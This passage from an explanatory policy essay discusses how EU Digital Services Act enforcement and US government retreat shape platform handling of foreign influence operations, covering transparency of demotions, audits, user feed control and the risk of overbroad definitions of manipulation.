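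The other two fines under the act were for online shops, €200 million for Temu and €550 million for AliExpress. The Commission can more easily show that an archive has missing entries than that a company handled an election badly. In the Romanian case, it also has to separate TikTok's failings from the conduct of the campaigns and the authorities. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that other European elections could provide further evidence about TikTok, DailyBusiness.ro reported in October. Adding that evidence could strengthen the case but also prolong it.

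The fine on X led the company to promise a searchable advertising archive, free access to public data for eligible researchers and an outside audit of these changes, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). National regulators, consulted through their joint board, judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of the audit. The Commission accepted it anyway after clarifying several points. X has until January 2027 to carry out the plan, so it is too early to tell whether researchers will get what they need.

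The European Commission's scam case against Meta could also matter for influence operations. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) suggests that Meta verify its advertisers and criticises how it detects fake accounts that post advertisements in bulk. Doppelgänger bought Facebook advertisements through throwaway pages, and advertiser checks would have made this harder.

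Telegram, which helped to coordinate Georgescu's volunteers, is not among the services with these extra duties.

### Making pressure on rankings visible

Under Article 17 of the act, a platform that demotes a post for breaking the law or its own rules normally has to tell the author why. Platforms must also publish figures on the formal orders they receive from EU authorities. These rules would have exposed some kinds of secret demotion, but informal pressure can still go undisclosed. If an official calls a company and the company then decides that a post breaks its rules, it may tell the author about the rule but not about the call.

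A public record of officials' requests, including informal ones, would help close that gap. It would also help people who want to sue. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* failed largely because they couldn't connect an official's message to a likely restriction on their posts. Governments may need to delay publishing some requests during an investigation, but they can do so for a fixed period instead of keeping the requests secret permanently.

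Independent audits are useful only if the auditor knows what to test. The accounting firm KPMG said it lacked the information to give an opinion on TikTok's handling of risks in 2024. According to Albert, KPMG wanted documents explaining the reasons and criteria behind the Commission's cases against TikTok. An audit that checked only the rules would also have missed Yandex's list of approved outlets.

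Letting users control their feeds limits the effect of hidden changes to the ranking. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep a feed without profiling as their default, because its apps kept switching them back to a profiled one. But the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues suggests that switching away from a ranked feed may not undo the effects it has already had. A chronological feed is also easy to flood with posts, as users who searched for protests in China found in 2022.

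Thompson proposes a US federal law that would make more aggregate data about moderation public and give researchers access to platforms. Platforms have argued that some disclosure rules violate their freedom of speech. Even a good law of this kind would do little in Russia or China, where the government that would enforce it is the one pressuring platforms.

### The American retreat

While Europe expanded its rules, the United States dismantled much of its federal work on foreign influence. In 2025 the Trump administration closed the units at the State Department and the FBI and stopped the cybersecurity agency CISA's work on election disinformation. It also opposes the European approach, and that December it imposed entry bans on Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who had overseen the Digital Services Act, and on four campaigners against online hate and disinformation.

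The free-speech case for the retreat rests on a real error. Before the 2020 election, the FBI warned Facebook about a possible Russian disinformation operation concerning the Biden family. When the New York Post published a story based on Hunter Biden's laptop, Facebook demoted it while waiting for fact-checkers to review it. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that the story was not Russian disinformation and that the company shouldn't have demoted it. The story's large audience, which Thompson notes, doesn't make the demotion harmless. The FBI's warning could affect how Facebook treated a lawful article about a presidential candidate's family even without an order.

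Critics also objected that the State Department's centre had funded the Global Disinformation Index, a British group that rated several conservative American outlets as risky for advertisers. The centre said its grant was for work abroad, but the government was still supporting an organisation whose ratings could cost American publishers money.

The security argument for government involvement is that only the government can do some of this work, such as the federal investigations of Meliorator and Doppelgänger. The government could also warn the public without asking a platform to remove anything. In October 2024, for example, a video appeared to show someone destroying ballots for Trump in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. Local officials said it was fake, and the next day three federal agencies attributed it to Russia.

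The administration still supports exposing foreign operations in some form. Sarah Rogers, the State Department official who had attacked the department's former centre, welcomed X's announcement about Chinese accounts as a shift towards "counterspeech and exposure". DiResta replied that her Stanford group and the old Twitter used to do exactly that.

Most of the free-speech complaints are about officials contacting platforms and supporting groups that rate domestic speech. Congress could restrict both without giving up investigations, indictments and public warnings. Officials could still make false or partisan accusations in public, but others could at least challenge them.

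### Who decides what to demote?

A government that can make platforms demote foreign manipulation has to define it, and can later broaden the definition. Romanian authorities, for example, asked TikTok to remove everything that showed Georgescu's image. In an open letter, 21 Romanian civil society groups criticised TikTok and the Commission for doing too little, and condemned the national authorities for ignoring the act when they tried to restrict speech. China's rules go further, banning fake engagement but also requiring platforms to promote official values.

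The safest rules target concealment, such as fake identities, bought engagement and undisclosed payment. A platform can enforce them without deciding whether a post about Ukraine or electricity prices is true. These rules will miss some manipulation, such as misleading posts by real people who sincerely agree with a foreign government. That is a reasonable trade-off, because a rule that caught those posts would also catch ordinary dissent.

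Even a rule about concealment needs someone to check how companies and officials apply it. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to assess risks to freedom of expression as well as to elections, but Liberties, a European civil rights group, found that the platforms' risk reports largely neglected the suppression of political content. TikTok's report did cover elections and public debate at length, giving them eight pages, according to the digital rights group EFF.

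Telling authors about a demotion and letting them appeal to someone independent of both the platform and the government would catch some mistakes. The notice would also alert covert operators that the platform had found their accounts. That helps them a little, but they can replace an account for a dollar or two, while a real dissident may have no other way to learn why people stopped seeing their posts.
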